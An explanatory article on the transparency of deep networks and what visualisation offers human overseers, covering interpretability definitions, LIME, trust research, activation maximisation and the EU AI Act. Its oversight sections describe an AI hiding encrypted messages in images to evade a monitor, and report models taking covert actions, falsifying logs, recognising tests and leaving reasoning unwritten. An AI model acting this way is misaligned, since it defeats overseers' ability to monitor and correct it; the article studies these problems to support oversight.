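# Transparency of deep networks: what visualisation can and cannot tell a human overseer

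## What does it mean to call a deep network transparent?

A deep neural network's behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote down. Deep networks sort photographs, transcribe speech and produce text, and the people who depend on them often want to know why a network gave a particular answer. When they cannot find out, they call the network opaque, or a black box. A network is transparent to the degree that a person can understand how its internal computation produces its behaviour. Transparency matters most to an overseer, the person responsible for deciding whether others may rely on a system and whether to correct or stop it. Much of the research on transparency uses visualisations, which are images, heat maps, plots or pages of examples that show what a part of a network responds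 to.

Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that transparency can refer to a property of the AI system or to the situation of the human who is trying to know something about it. The definition above involves both, so the same network can be more transparent to an engineer than to a doctor.

### A small image classifier

Suppose someone wants a program to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Each photograph is a grid of 64 by 64 grey dots, which the computer stores as 4,096 numbers, one for the brightness of each dot. The basic unit of a deep network, the neuron, takes in many numbers and puts out one. It multiplies each incoming number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f, for example one that replaces every negative number with zero. The result, a =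 f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), is the neuron's activation for that photograph.

Neurons are arranged in layers. Suppose the first layer has 100 neurons, and each receives all 4,096 brightness values. Each of the 50 neurons in the second layer receives the 100 activations of the first. A single output neuron turns the second layer's 50 activations into a number between 0 and 1, which the user reads as the probability of "wolf". The network has 414,801 weights and biases in total. A network is deep when it has several layers between input and output, and the deep networks in practical use are far larger than this one.

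The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them rather than a person. The program feeds the network photographs, compares each output with the correct label, and uses a procedure called backpropagation to work out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Only the error on the training photographs guides these changes. If snow appears behind every wolf and behind no husky, weights that respond to pale ground can lower the error just as well as weights that respond to muzzles and ears.

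Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built a classifier with this fault. They picked 20 photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They ran the photographs through the early layers of Inception, an image network Google had already trained, and trained a logistic regression, in effect a single output neuron, on the resulting activations. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

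An engineer can print out every weight of such a classifier, and every activation for any photograph. For this reason Thomas Fel, who researches vision networks, thinks "black box" is the wrong phrase and prefers "glass box". He said in an interview for Harvard's Kempner Institute that people can see all the numbers inside, but "we just don't know what it means yet" (Lang, 2026, *A Beautiful Puzzle*). In the first layer of the small network, a weight still has a plain meaning. If a neuron has large positive weights on the bottom rows of dots and small ones elsewhere, it responds to bright ground, and its 4,096 weights, displayed as an image, show a pale band along the lower edge. A weight in the second layer gives only how strongly one first-layer neuron influences one second-layer neuron. Its meaning depends on what the first neuron responds to, on the 99 other weights leading into the second,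 and on what the output neuron does with the result. So although the printout is complete, no single line of it shows that the network treats snow as a sign of a wolf.

Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, complain more generally that people sometimes equate being able to see a system with being able to know how it works and govern it. Fel would say that someone understood a trained network if they could derive from its weights a minimal description of its computation that explained its predictions and was compact enough for a researcher to inspect and criticise.

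### Several senses of the word

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term. He distinguished three kinds of transparency, in which a person understands the whole model, its parts, or the algorithm that trained it.

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. At one multiplication a second, a person would need nearly five days without a break to work through the small wolf network's calculations for a single photograph. The obstacle is size, which is not specific to neural networks. Lipton therefore concluded that very large linear models, unwieldy lists of rules and deep decision trees can all be less transparent than a compact network.

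Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. The wolf network's inputs are easy to explain because each is the brightness of a dot. They are easier to explain than the inputs of many simpler models, which engineers have heavily reworked. Beyond the first layer, the network is hard to explain, at least until someone finds out what the individual neurons respond to, and much of the work on visualisation tries to do this. Lipton adds that an intuitive reading of a weight can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

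His last sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. For linear models, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. Lipton found no comparable proof for deep networks in 2016. The training methods worked well, but nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. An overseer may gain little from such a guarantee. The only part of their classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained on their 20 photographs was a logistic regression, which is a linear model, and it still learned to rely on the snow.

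Later writers have used Lipton's terms in ways that change whether deep networks count as transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines algorithmic transparency as the mathematical process from input to output being fully open to scrutiny, a definition that Fel's glass box arguably meets. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three senses as nested levels, so that a simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's own definitions do not imply this, because a person can work through a network of three neurons with pencil and paper without having any proof about how its training converges.

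Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, considers scientists who depend on computations too complex to follow, and distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that take it from input to output. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used.

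Creel notes that a network involves two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces. Engineers know the first because they wrote it. For the snow classifier, the second would be something like "if the bottom of the picture is bright, answer wolf", but this rule appears nowhere in the code, which contains only instructions to multiply, add and pass the result on. Creel grants that someone with access to the weights can trace each neuron's response through the layers to the final classification and so, at least for smaller networks, knows how the code realises the algorithm. But functional transparency is still missing, because the trace leaves it unclear how much each neuron contributed and why the network classified the image correctly.

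Run transparency is easier to get, at least in part. An engineer can log the activations for one photograph and check the training data. That would have been enough to find the problem with the snow classifier, because there were only 20 photographs and every wolf was in front of snow. Creel's example is the risk scores that courts use to predict reoffending. Skewed records of prior arrests can bias these scores, and inspecting the algorithm or the code will not reveal the bias. However, nobody can look through millions of training photographs as they could look through 20.

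Creel and Lipton disagree about how to classify visualisations. Lipton treats them as post-hoc interpretation, which may give useful information but often does not show how the model works, though he admits that his dividing line is not absolute. Creel counts them as a partial form of run transparency. When Google researchers generated images of what their network responded to as "dumbbell", the dumbbells had arms attached, and the researchers guessed that the training photographs had rarely shown a dumbbell without somebody holding it. They had learned something about the data, which supports Creel's view, but the computation inside the network remained about as obscure as before, which supports Lipton's.

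### What an overseer might have

In practice, an overseer could gain at least four different things from a network's transparency, and gaining one does not guarantee the others.

The most modest kind of transparency is a picture of what some part of the network responds to. For the wolf network, this might be an artificial image, or a set of real photographs, that strongly activates one neuron. If the picture is full of white ground, the overseer has reason to think that the network registers white ground somewhere. But the picture doesn't show whether the label "wolf" depends on white ground, because the later layers may give that neuron almost no weight.

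An explanation of a single output links that output to particular parts of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues produced such explanations with LIME, a method that does not examine the inside of the network. LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out patches at random, and records the classifier's answer to each altered version. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those answers, using only a few patches and counting the versions closest to the original most heavily. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation. For a husky that the classifier had labelled "wolf", those patches showed snow. The explanation holds only for that photograph and versions close to it, and Ribeiro and colleagues say that a single explanation is not enough to judge a model as a whole. LIME cannot explain some behaviour at all. If a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures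 "retro", for example, no selection of patches will explain why.

An overseer who has grasped the rule can also predict how the classifier will label a photograph nobody has tried yet, for instance that it will label a husky on a ski slope "wolf". These predictions depend on the exact rule, because the trigger was snow *or* a light background at the bottom. Someone who concluded from a display that the trigger was snow alone would expect "husky" for a wolf on a pale beach, and would probably be wrong. People can also learn to predict a classifier's answers without looking inside it, by watching enough of them.

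A guarantee covers every possible input, for example that no photograph of a husky will ever be labelled "wolf". With 256 shades of grey, the number of different pictures that fit on a grid of 64 by 64 dots is 9,865 digits long, so testing cannot cover them all and a guarantee requires a proof. Some proofs are easy and require no understanding of the weights. For example, the small network's output can never exceed 1 because of the function that the output neuron applies. The guarantee about huskies is much harder to prove, partly because it would need an exact statement of which grids of dots are photographs of huskies, and nobody has one. Good performance on test photographs falls far short of a guarantee. Lipton cites image networks that did well on ordinary test data but gave wrong answers after alterations too slight for a person to notice.

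### Trust and trustworthiness

A display may also do nothing for an overseer except make her more confident. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) separates trust, an attitude of the person, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. A person trusts a system if she believes it can keep to some contract and accepts the risk that it will not. The system is trustworthy if it can keep to that contract. Either may exist without the other, and the contract has to be explicit. The snow classifier may be trustworthy for sorting pictures like the 20 in its training set, but it is useless for telling wolves from huskies in other pictures.

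On this account, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface, which often accompanies a good model because a large budget tends to pay for both. A user who trusts the system because of its interface would still trust it if the model got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even when the model is good.

Explanations can lead people to trust a bad classifier less. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students, who had all taken a machine learning course, the snow classifier's answers for ten pictures. It got eight right but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a feature it might be using. After seeing the LIME explanations for the same pictures, only 3 still trusted it and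 25 mentioned the snow. The sample was small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested only a bad classifier and describe no comparison group that answered twice without explanations, so we cannot tell whether the students had learned to distinguish good classifiers from bad ones or had become more suspicious of classifiers in general.

Other experiments found that explanations increased trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), which studied a system for Bayesian optimisation (a way of searching for good settings with few trials), participants' total scores on a trust questionnaire rose whether the explanation took the form of rules, a visual display or language. Such a questionnaire measures how much people trust a system, and more trust is good only if the system deserves it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which people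 took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence. When the model was wrong, they did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found something similar for language models. Participants rated after-the-fact explanations, generated independently of the model's reasoning, most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. The more convincing an explanation was, the worse participants became at catching wrong answers. Those explanations were text, and pictures of neurons may well affect people differently.

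Jacovi and colleagues propose a test that would work for either. It measures people's trust before and after a change in how good the model really is. In the wolf example, one could show people the answers of a classifier trained on both animals in all kinds of scenery, with some display attached, and then switch to the snow classifier with the same kind of display. If their trust did not fall, it rested on something other than the classifier's quality.

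## Why might trust and oversight require looking inside?

The test that Jacovi and colleagues propose only works for someone who already knows how good the model is. An overseer usually doesn't know that, and it is what she most needs to find out. She can try the system on many inputs and count its mistakes, which is how engineers check most products. A number of AI safety researchers think this will not be enough for advanced AI systems, and that somebody will have to understand the computation inside them. Their argument has four premises:

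1. An overseer has to know how a system will act in situations where nobody has tested it.
2. Tests of behaviour cannot tell her this when there are too many possible inputs to cover, or when a model acts differently because it recognises a test.
3. The computation inside a network determines its behaviour, so anyone who understood the computation would know how the network will act.
4. People can reach that understanding in practice.

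Some people conclude from this that looking inside is necessary, and that nobody should rely on a system for anything important until someone understands its computation. Others draw the weaker conclusion that looking inside is useful because it gives an overseer evidence she would otherwise lack.

The strong conclusion needs an assumption beyond the four premises, that only tests and inspection can supply the knowledge. An overseer might have other sources, such as a mathematical proof or a long record of use. The conclusion does not depend on the fourth premise, because if understanding is necessary and nobody can reach it, the overseer should leave the system switched off. The weak conclusion requires only that partial understanding sometimes corrects a mistaken judgement, as it seems to have done for most of the students who had trusted the snow classifier.

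### How much an overseer has to know

A rough error rate is enough for sorting holiday photographs, but showing that failures are very rare takes many tests. Suppose a system fails on an unknown fraction p of inputs, and an engineer tests it on n inputs drawn at random from those it will receive in use. The chance that she sees no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below a limit L, she needs (1 − L)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/L tests without a failure. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million inputs therefore takes about three million such tests. If people then use the system ten million times a day, it could still fail almost ten times a day.

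Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, want not just a low error rate but a guarantee that after a certain period a system will make no significant mistakes. Random testing can't provide such a guarantee. The paper admits that this demand may seem extreme for ordinary uses of machine learning, but considers it essential where one small mistake could be catastrophic.

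The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble the inputs in use. If every wolf in the test set is standing in snow, even a million tests without an error provide no evidence about wolves on grass. This can happen by accident as well as in experiments. Taylor and colleagues repeat a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to identify types of bugs on microscope slides. It was remarkably accurate because the laboratory had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days, and the size of the bubbles in the slides varied with the day. Test slides from the same batches would have contained the same bubbles.

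The premise that computation determines behaviour sounds like a truism, because a network with the same weights and input gives the same output, apart from any randomness engineers add to word selection. But a printout of the weights also determines the output, so "understanding" has to mean something that lets a person predict the network's response to a new input without running the network on it. She would still need other information to estimate how often users send in particular inputs, such as pictures of ski slopes.

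Whether people can reach such an understanding of large networks is a matter for experiment, and so far the results are mixed.

### From informed oversight to an "MRI for AI"

The argument took a recognisable form in 2016, in work on training systems to earn high scores from a person who rates their actions. Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explained that this may be unsafe even when the person is cleverer than the system, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. They credited the point to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who called it the informed oversight problem. For example, a system that writes novels could copy an existing novel and reword it by some simple scheme. A reader could spot the copying by comparing the two books, but she would first have to know which book had been copied.

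Taylor and colleagues add a less plausible example that shows the difficulty more clearly. System A produces pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A is not hiding messages in them for a third party, C. Each dot's brightness is a binary number whose last digit makes no visible difference. In pictures without a message, the last digits are random. A could replace them with a message encrypted with C's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages but not to decrypt them. The encrypted message also looks random to anyone without C's private key, so B cannot tell the two kinds of picture apart, however intelligent it is and however many pictures it examines.

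B might do better if it could watch A at work, since encrypting a message takes extra steps that drawing a cat does not. *Informed oversight*, a short formal statement of the problem, considers this solution. B sees A's "thought processes" as well as A's chosen action, and can then use everything A knows to estimate how good the action is. But B has to understand something about how A's mind is organised. *Informed oversight* therefore favours a solution that makes only weak assumptions about A's internal organisation, and in that respect it relies less on looking inside than later versions of the argument do.

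Taylor and colleagues listed early techniques for visualising what neural networks represent, along with LIME and other methods, among the work that might let an overseer assess a system's internal reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. They called more transparent systems "a good first step", but thought nobody had yet dealt with the problem of a highly capable system that could manipulate or get round its supervisors, or even worked out what kind of guarantee would justify confidence in an overseer's assessment.

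MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced that work, compared it with another new research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain. That agenda included the related problem of how to supervise a system when human feedback is hard to obtain. Taylor and colleagues were concerned with systems that are complex and possibly deceptive, even if feedback is readily available.

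Amodei and Olah later helped to found the AI developer Anthropic, and Amodei became its chief executive. In 2025 his *The Urgency of Interpretability* argued that many of the dangers of AI come from opacity. Because developers do not understand the mechanisms inside their models, they cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so have trouble ruling it out. Deception is especially hard to test for. Amodei compares testing for it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, since the answer may be informative but is unreliable. He adds that opacity also makes it hard to find firm evidence that the danger exists, and suspects that this is one reason why opinions about it differ so much.

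Amodei's remedy is an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or to seek power. This is a more modest standard than the guarantees Taylor and colleagues wanted, because a scan can be useful even if it misses some problems. Amodei bet strongly that researchers would reach this point within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He supports the weak version of the conclusion when he writes that progress is "not an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance helps people find more problems. He comes close to the strong version when he calls it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work.

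Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West returned to the subject in 2026. According to Tech Edition's *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping*, they think future systems could learn to give evaluators the answers they expect instead of revealing their actual reasoning. One remedy they suggest is to improve testing by adding assessments closer to real conditions. They also fear that people may "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", a problem that neither better tests nor better scans would solve.

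### Models that recognise a test

In 2016, the idea that a system might behave well only when it is being examined was a thought experiment. There is now some evidence about it from language models.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a joint study with OpenAI of what they call scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to cite and apply written rules against covert and deceptive actions, then tested them in 26 scenarios that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

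Apollo Research points out that when covert actions disappear from tests after training, the training may have removed the tendency or taught the models to hide it better. After the training, explicit references to being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5% of samples in o3's written reasoning, and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini's. In counterfactual tests with o3, Apollo Research found that reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising the tests, though Apollo Research doesn't claim to know how much.

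The largest increase came from training unrelated to safety. Apollo Research compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run, which used reinforcement learning (training that rewards outputs for scoring well) to improve capabilities. The share of samples in which the model explicitly said it was being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

In March 2026 OpenAI published a follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which identified the run as part of o3's training. The rise appeared on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, although the run had included no such tests. On capability tests, remarks about alignment testing stayed at zero throughout. A broader category, covering any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, increased on both kinds of test. It increased even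 on a task where the total length of the reasoning hardly changed, so the increase was not merely a result of the model writing more.

This supports the second premise less strongly than the headline figure suggests. The premise requires a model to recognise a test and act differently because of it. During the capabilities run, the model recognised tests more and more often, yet on many of the alignment tests it misbehaved more often or about as often as before. Apollo Research also notes that models often guess wrongly about a test's purpose or what behaviour the testers want. The evidence that recognition changes behaviour comes mainly from the counterfactual tests on o3.

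One of OpenAI's results shows why an overseer might want to look inside a model. In a test called Log Falsification, a model has a strong incentive to falsify records. At the end of the capabilities run, the model took the misaligned action in 95.2% of samples and referred to grading or oversight in its reasoning in 54.9%. After safety training, when OpenAI released the model as o3, these figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. The model may have learned to keep honest records for the right reasons, or it may have learned to leave its thoughts about oversight unwritten. OpenAI reported that it was still working on a way to tell these apart. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish them, because the model would produce a clean record in either case.

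More realistic tests would help as long as a model cannot distinguish them from ordinary use. OpenAI warns that even then, a model might behave well only where it expects monitoring, and its behaviour elsewhere would remain unknown.

### Trusting what works

Doctors often rely on treatments without knowing how they work. Alex John London made this point against demands for explainable AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anybody knew its mechanism, and it remains uncertain why lithium steadies the mood of some patients. Theories of mechanism in medicine have also often been wrong. London therefore thought evidence of a diagnostic system's accuracy should count for more than an explanation of how it reaches its answers.

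For a system with one narrow task, this is a good argument against the strong conclusion. A hospital can try a scan-reading network on patients like those it will serve, and compare its answers with what doctors later find. But the comparison with drugs fails for a model that might recognise a test and act differently during it, which a drug cannot do, because the model's trial results would no longer predict its effects in use. Drugs also stay the same for decades while evidence about them accumulates, whereas AI developers often replace a model within months.

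In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argued that the concept is unclear and that people mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or detecting discrimination, which they could often achieve in other ways. Sometimes that is clearly right, as when an overseer who worries that a lending model treats two groups unequally compares its decisions and errors for the two groups without looking inside it. But if she wants to know whether a model is concealing something, most of the alternatives rely on behaviour that the model could have adapted to the test.

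In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a person can justifiably believe an opaque system's results without following its computation if the process behind them is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability includes technical checks of the software, tests of how it holds up when conditions change, its record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They also separate believing a result from acting on it. A doctor may have good reason to accept that a tumour is malignant and still need further reasons, including the patient's wishes, before she operates.

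This fits Jacovi and colleagues' account of warranted trust, since a track record is one way a system's trustworthiness can cause a person to trust it. A record of real use is also better evidence than a laboratory test if a model can recognise laboratory tests. But it includes only the failures that somebody noticed. If the novel-writing system had sold a hundred plagiarised books and no reader had noticed the plagiarism, its record would look perfect. And an overseer can't wait to see how often some failures happen, such as an AI system helping to release a dangerous pathogen. So a track record can justify trust where failures are visible, fairly frequent and tolerable, as may well be true of most medical software that reads scans. It is a much weaker reason to trust a capable system that might deceive people.

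### Simpler models, and systems too complex to explain

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin accepts that people should understand the models behind high-stakes decisions, and concludes that they should stop using black boxes for them. She objects to adding a second, simpler model to explain the first. If the second model always agreed with the first, the first would be unnecessary. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the first in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. She recommends models that people can understand directly. One example uses a few short rules about age, sex and number of previous offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again. According to Rudin, it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used.

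Rudin's argument is hard to dispute for decisions based on a table of meaningful facts, and it weakens any claim that overseers need tools for looking inside complicated networks to make such decisions well. Photographs are more difficult because the brightness of a single pixel means nothing alone. Rudin discusses image networks that show similar parts of training pictures as reasons for their answers. These partly achieve her goal, although a deep network still determines what counts as similar. Nobody has produced a simple model with ability comparable to that of systems that converse, write software and carry out long tasks. An overseer could still refuse to use such systems for important decisions, and Rudin's argument is a reason to consider that seriously. But other people already use them, and somebody has to oversee those uses.

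Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone will be able to explain such systems from the bottom up. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that large networks are complex systems, like brains and the weather, whose behaviour arises from the interaction of many parts. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp may have to leave out too much to be accurate. This objection challenges the fourth premise, and if it holds for every way of looking inside, the argument from the four premises fails.

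The disagreement between Amodei and Hendrycks is narrower than it may appear, because Hendrycks and Hiscott also favour looking inside. They prefer to start from the top, with patterns of activation spread over many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and to study and adjust those patterns without tracing each connection. A weather forecaster likewise can't follow individual molecules of air, but by measuring pressure and temperature she predicts tomorrow's rain much better than someone who has only kept a diary of wet days, though she is sometimes wrong. Such understanding supports the weak conclusion and might satisfy Amodei's hope for a scan that finds most problems, but it couldn't provide the guarantees that Taylor and colleagues asked for. Amodei and Hendrycks disagree largely about what researchers will manage to find, so experiments can help to resolve the disagreement.

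### Reading what the model writes

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can read these steps without a theory of how the model's neurons work. Apollo Research's and OpenAI's figures on test recognition all come from remarks in the chain of thought, so it is worth taking seriously as evidence.

An earlier form of the idea appears in work on informed oversight. Taylor and colleagues describe Christiano's suggestion that a system produce a report along with each action to help the overseer judge it. If the system wrote a novel, for instance, the report could list the books that the novel borrows from. Training would have to reward an informative report even when it exposed plagiarism and so lowered the novel's score. Taylor and colleagues also saw no obvious way to design a report that would reveal kinds of misconduct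 nobody had anticipated. A chain of thought is less restricted than such a report because it can include anything.

The network still produces this written reasoning, though, and its computation may include steps that never appear in the text. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that the results of its work with Apollo Research depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. That reasoning can be hard to read. In its study of the capabilities run, OpenAI found that the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be monitoring or grading it, and spotting them took extensive manual review. In some cases where the model misbehaved, the reason did not appear in the text. Penalising undesirable thoughts during training is risky, because the model may learn to stop writing them down.

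In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was less reliable for monitoring than that of earlier models, but that preserving this kind of monitoring remained a core goal. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI researchers had co-signed a 2025 paper that called written reasoning valuable but "fragile". OpenAI had built Astra with looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so let a network do more work without writing anything. Some safety experts were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. They told Fortune (2026) that other companies might take the technique further, until people could no longer follow the reasoning at all.

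While a model's written reasoning remains readable, overseers can read it more easily than they can study activations, which counts against the claim that oversight requires looking inside. The value of the text depends on whether it matches the computation that produces the answer. Researchers can test this partly from outside, by editing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. To find out what the model left out of the text, they may have to look inside.

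### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires transparency and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties, set out in Articles 13 and 14, fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, rather than on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

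Article 13 requires providers to make a system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that include the system's purpose, its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which using it may create risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

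Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available, to disregard or reverse it, and to stop the system. For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

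Neither article requires anyone to understand a network's internal computation. Heat maps or pictures of neurons might help a provider to comply, but so might error rates, records of past runs, clear instructions and a stop button. In the Act, "transparent" therefore means something much closer to "well documented" than to any of Lipton's three senses. This leaves a gap where tests are unreliable. If the snow classifier were a high-risk system, its instructions could warn deployers about pale backgrounds only if the provider had discovered or could have foreseen the problem. Amodei, writing about laws in general, thought it too early to require companies to scan their models' internals because it was not yet clear what such a law should specify.

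Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

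## How are pictures of a network's inner workings made?

Looking inside a network means turning its numbers into something a person can understand. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) use "feature visualization" for pictures of what a part of the network responds to, and "attribution" for methods, such as saliency maps, that credit the network's response to parts of a particular input.

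Researchers developed most of these methods on convolutional networks, the standard design for images in the 2010s. A neuron in such a network has weights for only a small patch of its input, and the network applies the same weights at every position. This produces a grid of activations called a channel. As Feucht and Bau (2024) point out in *Neuron Interpretation*, some people use "neuron" to mean the whole channel and others a single position in it. Olah and colleagues made most of their pictures for whole channels.

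### Computing the input that activates a neuron most

Activation maximisation produces an artificial input that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. The weights stay fixed while a program searches for the input x that maximises

a(x) − λR(x),

where a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) is a number that grows as the picture becomes less natural, and λ sets how much that counts. The program uses backpropagation, as in training, but adjusts the picture instead of the weights.

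Suppose a neuron with two inputs outputs max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2), and its inputs are restricted to length 1, meaning x₁² + x₂² = 1. The weighted sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ is largest when the input points in the same direction as the weight vector (3, 4). That vector has length 5, so the input that maximises the activation is (3/5, 4/5) = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation there is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 − 2 = 3.

Nobody can solve the equation like this for a real network, so the program moves towards the maximum in small steps, a procedure called gradient ascent. The gradient lists how fast the activation rises as each input increases. For the small neuron it is (3, 4) wherever the neuron is active. A search might start at (1, 0), where the activation is 1. Adding a tenth of the gradient gives (1.3, 0.4), and shrinking that back to length 1 gives roughly (0.96, 0.29), where the activation is 2.04. Two more steps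 raise it to 2.56 and then 2.80, and further steps bring it closer to 3. A search from (−1, 0) would never move, because the weighted sum there is −5, so the neuron outputs 0 and small changes to the input don't change the output. Maximising the sum itself, before the neuron replaces negative values with zero, avoids this problem.

Without the limit on length, the activation could grow without bound. A penalty can also prevent this. If R(x) is x₁² + x₂² and λ is 2.5, the maximiser is again (0.6, 0.8).

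A picture of this neuron would show only its peak, the point (0.6, 0.8). Yet the neuron also fires at (1, 0), with activation 1, and at (0, 1), with activation 2. It fires for every input of length 1 within about 66 degrees of the peak, which is 37% of the circle. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* illustrates a partial remedy, which is to display the peak together with changes to the input that barely affect the activation. For this neuron, adding 4 to x₁ and subtracting 3 from x₂ leaves the weighted sum unchanged.

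The peak can also be far higher than any ordinary input reaches. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports an image optimised for a computer model of the brain area that responds to faces. The modelled area responded about four times as strongly to this image as to a photograph of a face.

### The first pictures

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They used images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, and patches of natural photographs, 12 by 12 pixels. Their program started from random pixels, took a step along the gradient, rescaled the picture to the average length of the real examples, and repeated this until the activation had almost stopped rising. For a neuron in the first layer, the result is a scaled copy of its weights, as with the neuron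 above.

The activation of a third-layer neuron could have had many separate peaks, so the pattern found could have depended on where the search began. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting points and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. They also tested each neuron's pattern on the other neurons in its layer and found that it mostly activated the neuron it was meant for. These were small networks trained on simple pictures, so the results are weak evidence of how many peaks a neuron in a modern network has.

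Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They maximised the network's score for a class, such as a breed of dog, using the sum of the squared pixel values as R. They used the raw score rather than the probability that the network computes from all the scores, because a program can raise the probability of "goose" by lowering the scores of the other 999 classes, without making the picture look any more like a goose.

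Their pictures were recognisable, though a single image often mixed several views of the same object. A penalty on squared pixel values keeps those values from becoming too extreme, but it doesn't make neighbouring pixels similar, as they usually are in photographs.

### Why the result can look like noise

If R is missing or weak, gradient ascent on an image network tends to produce something close to television static that still activates the neuron very strongly. This happens partly because the image has so many dots. Suppose a neuron gives each of 4,096 dots a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, in no visible arrangement. Brightening the dots with positive weights by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and darkening the others by the same amount raises the weighted sum by about 4.1, though no single dot changes enough for a person to notice. Gradient ascent is very good at finding such combinations,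 and a(x) alone does not favour smooth surfaces or continuous edges.

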